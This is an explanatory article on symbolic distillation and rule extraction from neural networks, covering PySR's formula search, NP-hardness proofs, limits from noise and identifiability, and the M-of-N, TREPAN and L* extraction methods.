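# Distilling trained networks into symbolic laws and human-readable models

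## What it means to turn a trained network into a readable model

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple curve. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. Whatever the network has learned is then stored in the weights. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model by current standards, has about one and a half billion of them. Anyone can print them, but a person would learn almost nothing from reading them. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compared the work to gardening. You plant a seed, water it and get a tomato plant, "but how on earth does that tomato plant work?"

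Researchers have tried to turn the contents of trained networks into four readable forms. A formula relates quantities, as Newton's F = ma does. A rule set is a list of if-then statements, such as "if debts exceed half of income, refuse the loan." A program is a sequence of instructions, such as those for sorting a list. A plain English sentence might describe one part of a network, as in "this part of the language model becomes active on the names of cities." Formulas, rules and programs give a definite output for every input, so a computer can compare them with the network on a million cases, but someone has to decide what a plain English sentence implies before it can be tested.

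Much of the vocabulary comes from work on formulas. *Symbolic distillation* means replacing a trained network, or one part of it, with a readable formula or program fitted to its inputs and outputs. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) trained networks whose parts have separate jobs and recorded each part's inputs and outputs. They then searched for a formula that reproduced each part's outputs from its inputs, and replaced the parts with these formulas. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) packaged this procedure as software that can wrap any component of a network written in PyTorch, a widely used programming library.

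### How a computer searches for a formula

In ordinary regression, a person picks the form of the equation, such as a straight line, and the computer finds the slope and intercept. In symbolic regression, the computer finds the form too. Sparse regression falls between the two, because the computer picks terms from a list that the user wrote in advance. PySR, the open-source symbolic regression program that SymTorch uses, searches for equations with an evolutionary algorithm.

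It stores each formula as a tree. In the tree for x₀·x₀ + 2.46·cos(x₃), the root is the plus sign, and its two branches each start with a multiplication sign. The first multiplication sign has x₀ below it twice. The second has 2.46 and a cosine below it, with x₃ below the cosine. The tree has eight nodes, and this count is the formula's *complexity*. Users can also give operations different weights. SymTorch counts a sine or an exponential as three, so that these appear only where they improve the fit considerably.

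The search begins with 31 separate populations of 27 formulas each, according to the default settings in PySR's *API Reference*. PySR draws 15 formulas from a population and ranks them by a fitness that combines accuracy and size. The fittest wins this tournament with a probability of 0.982; otherwise a lower-ranked formula wins, which preserves some variety. PySR copies the winner and alters the copy. A mutation may change a plus sign to a times sign, substitute a different variable, adjust a constant, or grow or cut a branch. About once in forty steps, PySR instead uses crossover, in which two formulas exchange branches. If one formula contains x₀·x₀ and another contains cos(x₃), crossover can bring the two terms together in one formula.

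Constants need separate treatment. A formula with the right shape but the wrong constants can fit worse than one with the wrong shape, and random changes would take a very long time to reach 2.4566. So PySR regularly runs a standard numerical optimiser that adjusts the constants without changing the shape. PySR also simplifies the algebra (x + x + x becomes 3x) and moves good formulas between populations before repeating the cycle. According to the introductory guide to PySR, a run of 40 iterations contains hundreds of thousands of mutations and evaluations.

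None of this guarantees that the search will find the best formula. The user's settings also limit which formulas it can consider. By default, PySR combines variables and constants using only the four operations of arithmetic, up to a complexity of 30, so it can't recover a cosine in a law unless the user adds cosine to the allowed operations.

### Choosing one formula from many

A run ends with a list of formulas, the best one found at each complexity. Strike out every formula that a simpler one equals or beats in accuracy, and what remains is the *Pareto front*. Along it, more accuracy always costs more size. Somebody still has to choose, and PySR's score offers a way to do it. For each formula on the front, compare its loss (its average squared error, by default) with the loss of the next simpler one:

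score = [ln(loss of the simpler formula) − ln(loss of this formula)] ÷ (difference in complexity)

The score is the drop in log loss per added unit of complexity. A toy case, with invented numbers, shows the arithmetic.

| Complexity | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | none (nothing simpler to compare) |
| 5 | 0.02 | ln(0.50 ÷ 0.02) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.61 |
| 9 | 0.018 | ln(0.02 ÷ 0.018) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.026 |

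Going from complexity 3 to 5 cuts the loss by a factor of 25, and going from 5 to 9 cuts it by another tenth. PySR's default rule first discards any formula whose loss is more than 1.5 times the lowest on the list. That limit is 0.027 here, which excludes the formula of complexity 3. PySR then picks the formula of complexity 5 because it has the higher score of the remaining two.

In real output, the score can fall and then rise again as formulas grow more complex. In the sample run printed in PySR's *Simple and efficient symbolic regression*, the loss falls from 42.35 at complexity 1 to 3.44 at complexity 3, where the formula is x₀·x₀ and the score is 1.256. Adding a constant at complexity 5 scores only 0.012, but a cosine appears at complexity 6 and the score rises to 0.898. Someone who stopped at the first poor score would have missed the cosine term.

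The score is a rule of thumb for when a larger formula no longer improves the fit enough to justify its size, and it can miss the right formula. Tan and colleagues asked a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to add pairs of three-digit numbers and ran symbolic regression on its answers. The formula x₀ + x₁ was on the Pareto front, but the score favored a complicated formula with reciprocals and the sine of one of the addends. Tan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model mostly adds correctly, with some systematic errors. That may be so, but a sine has no obvious role in addition, and the extra terms could equally be a fit to a few wrong answers.

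### Fidelity, accuracy and truth

The addition example combines three criteria, but a formula can do well on one and badly on another. *Fidelity* is how closely the readable model agrees with the network. *Accuracy* is how closely it agrees with the world, on data not used in fitting. *Truth* here means that the formula is the law that produced the data, up to algebraic rearrangement.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the paths of planets well, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the gravitational force on a planet, and ran symbolic regression on its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses and to the inverse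 square of the distance. The resulting formulas looked nothing like this, and they differed depending on which part of the data was used.

The network predicted orbits accurately. The formulas summarised its force predictions, which is all that distillation requires, but they were nonsense as laws of gravity. A scientist who checked only the orbits might have concluded that the network had learned Newton's law, or might have announced a new and false law of gravity after checking only how well a formula fit the network.

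This evidence is incomplete, because a network that handles forces badly may still predict orbits in some orderly way. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for such a method in *From Kepler to Newton*. They traced part of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions, which sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins. At the start of training, the network had no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, the best linear readout of position from the network's internal codes reached an R² of only about 0.86, where 1 is perfect, and a network that represents the planet's position poorly can hardly compute its distance from the sun.

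Liu and colleagues then used continuous coordinates, added noise to the training sequences to keep small errors from compounding, and varied how many past positions the network could use. A network given a long history fitted an ellipse to the earlier positions and continued the curve, much as Kepler did, while one given only the most recent positions computed forces, as Newton did. Both networks predict the planet's next position, so good predictions cannot show which law a network uses. The result also shows that transformers can learn Newtonian mechanics, so the earlier study should not be read as evidence that they can't. Liu and colleagues could choose a suitable history length because they knew that Newton's equation needs only the current position and the one before it, but researchers looking for an unknown law would not have that information.

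A formula with low fidelity to its network sometimes predicts better than the network does. In their 2020 paper, Cranmer and colleagues also trained a network to estimate how much matter surrounds a clump of dark matter, holding back the densest fifth of the clumps from training. On the training data, the network had an average error of 0.0634 and the formula distilled from it 0.0811. On the clumps held back, the network's error rose to 0.142 and the formula's only to 0.0892. The formula was closer to the data where the two disagreed most, so a more faithful copy would have reproduced the network's mistakes. This is only one simulated dataset, but it shows that maximising fidelity is the wrong goal if the aim is prediction.

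In some problems, there is no true formula to compare a fitted one against. Particle physicists train networks to tell whether a jet, a spray of particles from a collision, began with a quark or a gluon. Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2026) point out in *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* that this distinction is ill-defined beyond the simplest approximation of the theory, and that the labels depend on the simulation that supplied them. They still fitted compact formulas to such a network's output, and one can measure how closely those formulas follow the network.

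### Why people want readable models

Scientists want formulas because they can reason with them. A formula is short, its parts have meanings, and it often holds beyond the data used to find it. Tan and colleagues remark that F = ma deliberately leaves out terms for air resistance or relativity, which would make it slightly more accurate in most settings but much harder to reason with.

Training a network first can make a formula easier to find than running symbolic regression directly on the data, where the search grows exponentially with the number of variables and operators. Cranmer and colleagues give the example of a quantity that depends on one unknown function nested inside another. With a billion candidates for each function, a direct search faces a billion times a billion combinations. A network built with two matching parts, such as a graph network that computes a message for each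 pair of objects and then sums the messages, allows each function to be searched for separately, which reduces the total to two billion candidates. A trained network can also generate as many extra data points as the search needs. However, any error in the network goes into the formula too.

Another motive is to reduce computation, since a short formula takes less work to evaluate than a large block of weights. Tan and colleagues tested this on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, whose 28 layers each contain a block that processes one position in the text at a time. They compressed the input of a block to 32 numbers and its output to 8, and fitted a formula for each of the 8. Replacing one block made the model only 2.4% faster and raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, by 0.444. Replacing four made it 9.8% faster while raising perplexity by no more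 than three points. Most of the damage came from the compression, which raised perplexity nearly as much even with the original blocks still running. The formulas are probably not readable either, because they draw on 32 variables that have no names.

The safety argument is more ambitious. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes a proposal by Olah, who at the time led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of networks. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns agents, systems that act in the world on their own. Olah's alternative, *microscope AI*, is to train a powerful model only to predict, look inside it to find out what it has learned, and let people act on that knowledge. Hubinger reports that Olah used Google Translate as an example: instead of its translations, people would want access to all the knowledge of language it contains.

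Olah himself thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, and put more hope in auditing, which means inspecting a model for faults before release. An auditor needs a faithful account of the model because the audit is meant to expose its mistaken beliefs, while someone who wants to act on the extracted knowledge needs it to be true, in fields where by assumption no human yet knows the answer. The readable model Olah pictured was also much longer than a formula. A kind of reverse compilation would turn the network into faithful, understandable code, perhaps as large as the whole Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. Symbolic distillation usually gives up some faithfulness to keep the result short, whereas Olah would accept enormous length to lose nothing. It is an open question how many people could read code that long.

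Evidence on how well these methods work comes in several forms. Proofs establish what a search can and cannot guarantee. In known-answer experiments, researchers generate data from a law or algorithm they have chosen, then check whether the method recovers it. Benchmarks repeat this test over many equations and count the successes. Other studies compare the accuracy of readable models and networks on the same data. Case reports, from cosmology to pure mathematics, cover problems whose answers nobody knew beforehand, so researchers must rely on good predictions on new data or a later proof to support the result.

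## What has been proved about finding formulas

Even with better software, a search for a formula can fail because there are too many candidates to try, the data are too noisy, several laws fit the data equally well, or the function has no short formula. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved theorems about each of these obstacles.

### The hardness proof

A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP, a large class of problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method.

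Many people had assumed that symbolic regression was NP-hard before Virgolin and Pissis (2022) proved it in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*. They started from an older hard problem, unbounded subset sum, which is to decide whether you can reach a target exactly by adding up given whole numbers, using each as often as you like. With 6, 10 and 15, you can reach 31, because 6 + 10 + 15 = 31, but you can't reach 29. Sums of 6s and 10s are always even, so reaching 29 would take an odd number of 15s. Three 15s exceed 29, and one leaves 14, which 6s and 10s cannot make.

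This can be written as a regression problem with a single observation, where the inputs are x₁ = 6, x₂ = 10 and x₃ = 15 and the output is 31. If addition is the only operation allowed, every formula is a sum of copies of the three variables, and a formula with zero error exists exactly when the subset sum problem has a solution. The formula x₁ + x₂ + x₃ fits perfectly, but if the output were 29, no formula would. A program that always found the best formula quickly would therefore also solve every subset sum problem quickly, because you would only have to check whether the formula's error was zero.

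In practice, symbolic regression also allows constants, and the formula "29" fits the second dataset. Virgolin and Pissis ruled this out by adding a second observation in which every input and the output are zero. Any constant in the formula must then be zero.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph*, object that this proof covers only sums, whereas real searches involve sines and square roots. One hard set of operations is enough to prove that the general problem, which allows any set, is hard. But the objection has some force, because hardness with addition alone does not imply hardness with richer sets. If you also allow multiplication and constants, a perfect fit is easy to find, because some polynomial passes through any finite set of points, as long as no two points have the same inputs and different outputs. Such a polynomial is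 usually long and useless, but the problem Virgolin and Pissis defined has no penalty for length.

The alternative proof by Song and colleagues treats each formula as a tree inside one large graph and relies on the known difficulty of finding the tree of lowest total weight that connects given points. The reduction seems to go in the wrong direction. A hardness proof has to turn every instance of the hard problem into a formula search, but this one presents formula search as a special case of the hard problem, and special cases of hard problems are often easy.

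Some NP-hard problems, including subset sum, are hard only when their numbers are enormous. You can test 29 by listing the totals from 0 to 29, ticking 0, and then ticking every total you can reach by adding 6, 10 or 15 to a ticked one. This is quick for 29, but a target with 100 digits would need a list of about 10¹⁰⁰ entries. Computer scientists call this *weak* NP-hardness, which is all the subset sum proof establishes.

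Starting instead from the exact cover problem proves *strong* NP-hardness, which persists even when all the numbers are small. Exact cover is an NP-hard problem in which you must choose from a collection of groups so that each person belongs to exactly one chosen group. To turn it into a dataset, each person becomes an observation and each group becomes an input variable, equal to 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. Every output is 1. A sum of variables then fits the data perfectly if and only if the corresponding groups include each person exactly once. The dataset contains only zeros and ones, so the hardness doesn't depend on large numbers.

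Both arguments concern the worst case. They imply that, if NP-hard problems have no fast methods, any fast method for finding formulas must fail on some datasets, but those datasets may look nothing like data from physics. In *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026) recovered all 120 formulas of the AI Feynman benchmark, a collection of physics equations, from noiseless data.

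### Counting the candidates

The longest formula in that benchmark has 40 nodes when drawn as a tree. Ibata and colleagues calculated that changing only the labels on this tree, while keeping its shape, already gives about 1.4 × 10³² candidates. A computer testing a billion per second would need roughly 300,000 times the age of the universe to test them all.

Such numbers come from counting possible trees. A tree with b two-input operations has b + 1 leaves. With p operations to choose from and v variables and constants for the leaves, each tree shape has pᵇ × vᵇ⁺¹ possible labellings. The number of shapes also grows with b, from 2 for two operations to 42 for five and 16,796 for ten. Multiplying the number of shapes by the number of labellings per shape gives the following totals.

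| Operations in the formula | Nodes | p = 4, v = 3 | p = 4, v = 10 | p = 8, v = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 36 | 400 | 800 |
| 2 | 5 | 864 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
| 5 | 11 | 3.1 × 10⁷ | 4.3 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| 10 | 21 | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |

For formulas with ten operations, going from 3 leaf symbols to 10 multiplies the number of possible formulas by more than half a million, and doubling the number of available operations multiplies it by 1,024. One-input functions such as sine would add more. In these totals, x + y and y + x count as two formulas, so there are fewer distinct functions, but still far too many to search one by one.

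A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy to solve. A navigation system can find the shortest of an astronomical number of routes by building it from pieces, because every stretch of a shortest route is itself the shortest way between its ends. Formulas rarely allow this. Half of the correct formula may fit the data worse than a straight line does, so a search that keeps only what fits well will discard it. One way to avoid this problem is to use a trained network to split the formula into parts.

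### When noise hides the formula

Even with unlimited time to compare every formula, noise could make the right one impossible to identify. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022) worked out roughly how much noise this takes in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*.

They ranked formulas by *description length*, the amount of information needed to write down the formula and then the data with the formula's help. A more complicated formula takes longer to write down but may leave smaller errors to record. For a formula m with k adjustable constants and a mean squared error E on N data points, the description length is approximately

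H(m) = (N/2) × [ln(2πE) + 1] + ((k + 1)/2) × ln N − ln p(m)

The first term is the penalty for errors and the second is the penalty for constants. In the third, p(m) is the formula's probability before anyone looks at the data. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues based it on how often each operation appears in a collection of real equations, so unusual or long formulas get a larger penalty. All three terms are measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

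The true formula is *learnable* from a dataset if no other formula has a shorter description. To test when this happens, researchers drew two formulas from their own distribution p(m), generated 40 datasets at each noise level and searched for the formula with the shortest description. This was always the true formula at low noise and a trivial one, such as a constant, at high noise, with an abrupt transition between the two phases. With 100 points from one of the formulas, other formulas began to have shorter descriptions on some datasets when the standard deviation of the noise was about 0.6, and did so on nearly all datasets when it was above 2.

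A short calculation gives an estimate of where the change occurs. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise and V the variance of the true formula's values over the sampled range. The true formula has an average squared error of s². A constant misses the signal as well as the noise, so its error is s² + V. Let k now be the number of constants in the true formula, and let D be the number of extra nats it takes to write the true formula instead of the constant, leaving out the cost of the values of its constants. The two description lengths are equal when

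ln(1 + V/s²) = [2D + (k − 1) ln N] / N

For large N the right-hand side is small, and ln(1 + V/s²) is then close to V/s². Solving for s gives the threshold:

s ≈ √( V N / (2D + (k − 1) ln N) )

With V = 1, D = 5 and k = 3, the threshold is about 2.3 for 100 data points and 4.3 for 400. So 400 points could in principle be enough to identify a formula when the noise is four times as large as the signal. The threshold is only an upper limit, because the calculation compares the true formula only with a constant, and some other formula may be preferred to the true one at lower noise. For the two formulas in the experiments, the limit was close to the observed change.

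Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues also trained small neural networks on the same data. At high noise, the networks predicted new points as well as any method could. At low noise, the selected formula's errors kept shrinking with the noise, but the networks' errors stopped falling because the networks still interpolated imperfectly between data points. The comparison favours formulas, since short formulas had generated the data.

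The threshold rises without limit as N grows, but the calculation assumes that the errors are independent from one point to the next. A network makes the same error every time it receives the same input, and usually a similar one on nearby inputs. In distillation, the network can label as many new inputs as you want, but the extra labels will show those errors in finer detail without averaging them out.

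### When several laws fit the same data

A planet on a perfectly circular orbit is always at the same distance from the sun, so its motion reveals the force only at that distance. The same orbit could be produced by gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance, or by a spring-like force, which grows in proportion to it. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari, 2026) uses this example to explain *identifiability*. A law is identifiable from a set of data if no other law under consideration fits the data equally well.

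They test for it with a table called the moment matrix. Each entry is the product of two candidate terms, averaged over all the states in the data. In units where the planet's distance r is 1, the terms r and 1/r² always equal 1, so all four entries are 1. The matrix's eigenvalues, which measure how strongly different changes to the coefficients would show up in the data, are 2 and 0. The eigenvalue of 0 corresponds to adding some spring force and removing the same amount of gravity. This change has no effect on the data, so more observations of the same orbit would not help. If the orbit were slightly stretched, with distances of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 equally common, the smaller eigenvalue would be about 0.03, and enough precise data could distinguish the two laws.

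Gallo and colleagues then tried PySR and SINDy, a sparse regression program, on a three-variable model of the atmosphere called Lorenz-84. Depending on the value of one constant, the model settles into a fixed state, repeats a cycle or behaves chaotically, while the form of its equations stays the same. They scored the recovered equations from 0 to 1 for correct terms and coefficients.

Neither SINDy nor PySR scored above 0.25 on the fixed state with up to 10,000 noiseless points. On a small cycle, SINDy levelled off at about 0.64 and PySR at 0.89, but both reached 1 when they could use only the terms in the true equations. On a larger cycle and in all five chaotic cases, both scored at least 0.99 with about 2,100 points. When Gallo and colleagues removed every true term from the list of candidate terms, SINDy still predicted held-out data from the small cycle with an R² of 1.00 in two runs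 out of five. Testing predictions on the same cycle would therefore not have revealed that those equations were entirely wrong.

Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly conflicting conclusion in *When is a System Discoverable from Data? Discovery Requires Chaos*. They allowed any equation made of analytic functions, a very broad family of smooth functions, rather than a short list of terms. They proved that a system with a conserved quantity is then never identifiable from a single trajectory. For example, if a pendulum swings with a constant energy E = 5, you can add any term multiplied by (E − 5) to the true law. The added term is zero throughout the swing, so the new law fits the data perfectly but gives different predictions at any other energy. The same construction works for several trajectories, with one such factor for each.

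Chaotic systems can avoid this problem because their trajectories cover much more of the space of possible states. Shumaylov and colleagues proved that, in three dimensions, only one analytic law fits a trajectory that traces out a shape with a dimension above 2. The Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection, meets this condition because its shape has a dimension of about 2.06.

The results are compatible because they concern different sets of possible laws. A smaller set leaves fewer laws for the data to rule out. Shumaylov and colleagues acknowledge this, and show that knowing a conservation law in advance can make a non-chaotic system identifiable. The claim that identifying a law "requires chaos" is therefore too strong for symbolic regression, which always works with a limited set of operations.

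Simple laws can still be ambiguous. *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025) compares dense linear systems, in which most variables affect each other, with sparse ones, in which few do. Randomly chosen dense systems are almost always identifiable, but sparse ones have a positive probability of not being identifiable, which is a problem for methods that deliberately look for sparse equations. A sparse system might, for example, contain two variables that nothing affects. Both stay constant, so one trajectory isn't enough to tell which of them is driving a third.

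The same limit applies to partial differential equations, which describe quantities that vary in both space and time. Morina, Scholl and Holler (2026), in *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data*, proved that as measurements become complete and noiseless, networks built from readable operations recover a law that fits them, provided the networks can express one. That law is certain to be the true one only under an extra identifiability condition.

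Training a network first does not remove the ambiguity. A network trained on a circular orbit will return a force for any distance, but at distances other than the orbit's radius, its outputs depend on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to fit some functions over others when the data allow several. A formula distilled from those outputs may clearly describe this bias rather than the actual force law.

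### Functions that have no short description

The results so far concern finding a short formula that exists, but a counting argument shows that most functions have none. A function that takes n yes-or-no inputs and returns yes or no can be written as a table with 2ⁿ rows. Each row can have either answer, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ such functions, or 2¹⁰²⁴ for ten inputs. But there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits, whether they are formulas, programs or English sentences stored as text. Therefore, at most one ten-input function in 2²⁴ (about 17 million) has a description at least 25 bits shorter than its 1,024-bit table.

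The functions people care about are not random picks from this collection. Physical laws have short formulas, and a network with a hundred yes-or-no inputs and a million weights is already far shorter than its table of 2¹⁰⁰ rows. The argument rules out a method guaranteed to find a short equivalent for every function, but it does not prove that any particular network lacks one.

The length of the shortest description also depends on the language it is written in. The parity function returns 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. A decision tree asks about one input at a time and branches on the answer. To compute parity, it must ask about every input on every path, because flipping an input that it skipped would change the correct answer but not the tree's output. A tree for n inputs therefore needs 2ⁿ leaves, or 1,048,576 for 20 inputs. A program needs only a few lines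 for any n. It starts with 0, goes through the inputs, and switches between 0 and 1 whenever it reaches an input that is 1.

Arithmetic can do it briefly too. With inputs of 0 and 1, parity equals

[1 − (1 − 2x₁)(1 − 2x₂) … (1 − 2xₙ)] / 2

Multiplying out the brackets, however, gives a sum of 2ⁿ − 1 terms. Sparse regression on a list of products of the inputs would have to find all of them, so the function would not look sparse. If an attempt to distil a network into a small tree or a short sum fails, the network may still be computing something simple that those forms can't express compactly.

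### Questioning the network

Finding a small decision tree that matches a network's answers can be hard even with unlimited access to those answers. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) proved in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* that, even with such access, finding a tree as small as the smallest correct one is NP-hard. This holds even if the tree may be wrong on a small fixed fraction of inputs.

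Their proof starts from the vertex cover problem, which is to find the fewest points in a road network such that every road touches at least one of them. They define a function with one input per point, which returns 1 when exactly two inputs are on and a road joins those two points. A tree can test the points in a cover first and stop if all of them are off, since no road can then join two points that are on. A smaller cover therefore gives a smaller tree. The full proof enlarges this difference until the size of the smallest cover can be determined from the size of the smallest tree. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) shows that finding a tree remains hard even if it may be larger than the smallest one by any constant factor.

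Using a network's internal values can help more than only observing its outputs. In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) considered networks that behave exactly like a small decision tree. Suppose that each intermediate step of the tree, such as "input 3 is on and input 7 is off", equals a weighted sum of the network's internal values. Boix-Adserà proved that a fast algorithm can then extract the tree when all inputs are equally likely, and used the algorithm to recover trees from networks trained on them. For other distributions of inputs, the guaranteed running time can double with each extra level of the tree. The result depends heavily on the assumption about internal values, and it doesn't apply to networks whose function has no small tree.

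Questions about a readable model may also be easier to answer than questions about the network it replaces. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares decision diagrams (a generalisation of decision trees), single-layer networks and networks with several layers.

| Question about a yes-or-no model | Decision diagram | Single layer | Several layers |
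|---|---|---|---|
| How few inputs must change to change the answer? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these inputs alone settle the answer? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles it? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many of the remaining cases get a yes? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Every entry other than "fast" means that no fast method exists under standard assumptions, and researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Networks with several layers are the hardest model, or tied for hardest, on every question, but no model is easy on all of them. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) applies the same kind of analysis to the search for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular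 job.

Even checking that a model's decisions never depend on a certain input can be hard. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) proved that this problem is coNP-complete for models given as compact circuits. Simas also studied a classifier of handwritten digits that reads an image as 16 blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven of the blocks were enough to reproduce all its decisions on 510 held-out images, but 15 were needed to do so on all 4.3 billion possible images. Because the classifier was a decision tree, Simas could establish that 15 were needed without trying every image.

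## Rules, trees and automata extracted from networks

Finding the smallest decision tree that copies a network is NP-hard, but a tree or a list of rules can be useful without being the smallest. Researchers have extracted such models since the late 1980s and usually judge them by fidelity, measured here as the share of inputs on which the extracted model and the network give the same answer.

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, sorted rule-extraction methods partly by how much of the network they inspect. *Decompositional* methods use the weights to turn each neuron into a rule. *Pedagogical* methods use only the network's outputs on chosen inputs. *Eclectic* methods combine the two.

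### Turning a neuron into a rule

A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose three yes-or-no inputs each have a weight of 2 and the threshold is 3. One active input contributes only 2, but any two contribute 4, so the neuron is equivalent to the rule "at least 2 of these 3".

Real weights are rarely equal, so the M-of-N method sorts a neuron's incoming links into groups of similar weight and gives every link its group's average. Towell and Shavlik (1993) introduced the method in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*. It drops groups that can't affect the outcome, retrains the thresholds and writes what remains as rules. In one example, a neuron has four links with a weight of 1.1 and three with a weight of 6.1. The small links add at most 4.4, so the total is at most 10.5 with one large link active and at least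 12.2 with two. The threshold lies between these totals, so the small links never matter and the rule is again "at least 2 of 3".

Earlier methods listed every combination of inputs that would activate the neuron. This takes three rules for "2 of 3" but 252 for "5 of 10". Towell and Shavlik's version of this approach produced 322 rules for a network that recognises promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. M-of-N produced fewer than 14, not counting extra rules that its final simplification step can create. It benefited from 14 rules from the biology literature that the researchers had built into the network before training. Many neurons therefore started with a known meaning that the extracted rules could refer to, whereas those in an ordinary network do not.

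On the training examples, the M-of-N rules gave the same answer as the promoter network 99% of the time. They agreed 93% of the time with a second network, which finds the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. When the networks were wrong, however, the rules agreed with them only 10% and 31% of the time, respectively. These two figures come from few cases, because the networks made few errors on their training examples. Even so, an auditor who read only the rules would have missed most of the networks' mistakes.

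### Growing a tree by querying the network

TREPAN, the method of Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, ignores the weights. It starts with a tree that has a single leaf and repeatedly replaces a leaf with a question. The next leaf to replace is the one with the highest value of

(share of cases that reach the leaf) × (1 − fidelity at the leaf)

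A leaf that receives 40% of cases and matches the network on 70% of them scores 0.12, so it comes before a leaf that receives 10% of cases and matches the network on 50% of them, which scores 0.05.

Programs that learn trees directly from data have few examples to work with deep in the tree. TREPAN generates additional examples. At a leaf covering patients over 60 with chest pain, for instance, it generates such patients and labels them with the network's predictions until it has at least 1,000 cases. It then picks the question that best separates the cases by predicted class, which can be an M-of-N question. Splitting stops when nearly all the cases at a leaf get the same prediction, or when the tree has 15 questions. TREPAN draws each feature separately, so a generated patient may combine values that never occur together in reality, and the tree may use some of its questions to separate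 such patients.

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees from data, on held-out examples.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in tree (TREPAN / C4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 / 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 / 11.2 |
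| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 / 155.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 / 20.1 |

The trees copied from networks were smaller and more accurate than those learned directly from data, although the difference in accuracy on promoters was not statistically significant. On promoters, TREPAN's trees disagreed with the networks on 14.3% of sequences but were 3 points less accurate than the networks. Since there are only two possible answers, the trees must have been right and the networks wrong on about 5.7% of all sequences, and the reverse was true on about 8.7%.

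The more recent *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) had similar results. Its extracted rules were 94% accurate, compared with 96.3% for the network and 84.4% for a tree trained on the data. Some of the rules' advantage over the tree may come from selection, because the researchers tried several network designs and reported the five best.

Fidelity alone can't show whether a copy has kept a network's advantage. Suppose a network is right 94% of the time and a tree learned from the data is right 90% of the time. A copy that matches the network in 96% of cases may still be only 90% accurate, no better than the tree, if it differs from the network only where the network is right. *Faithful to What?* (2025) makes this kind of comparison between a network, a linear model fitted to the network's predictions, and a linear model fitted to the data.

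### Automata for networks that read sequences

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of internal numbers after each symbol. Its natural readable counterpart is a *finite automaton*, a set of states connected by arrows, with one arrow out of each state for every symbol. The automaton follows the matching arrow for each symbol it reads, then accepts or rejects the sequence based on the state it ends in. For example, an automaton with two states can compute parity for sequences of any length.

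If different input sequences leave the network with exactly the same internal numbers, each distinct list of numbers can serve as a state of an automaton. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) extracts automata this way. In most networks the numbers vary slightly, so some older methods divided each number's range into intervals and treated each combination of intervals, called a cell, as a state. Dividing the ranges of 50 internal numbers into just two intervals each gives 2⁵⁰ cells.

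*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) instead uses L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an automaton from two kinds of query. One is the *membership query*, which is answered by running the network on a sequence to see whether the network accepts it. L\* uses the results to determine which beginnings of sequences lead to the same state. If the network accepts only balanced parentheses, "(" and "((" must lead to different states, because adding ")" balances the first but not the second.

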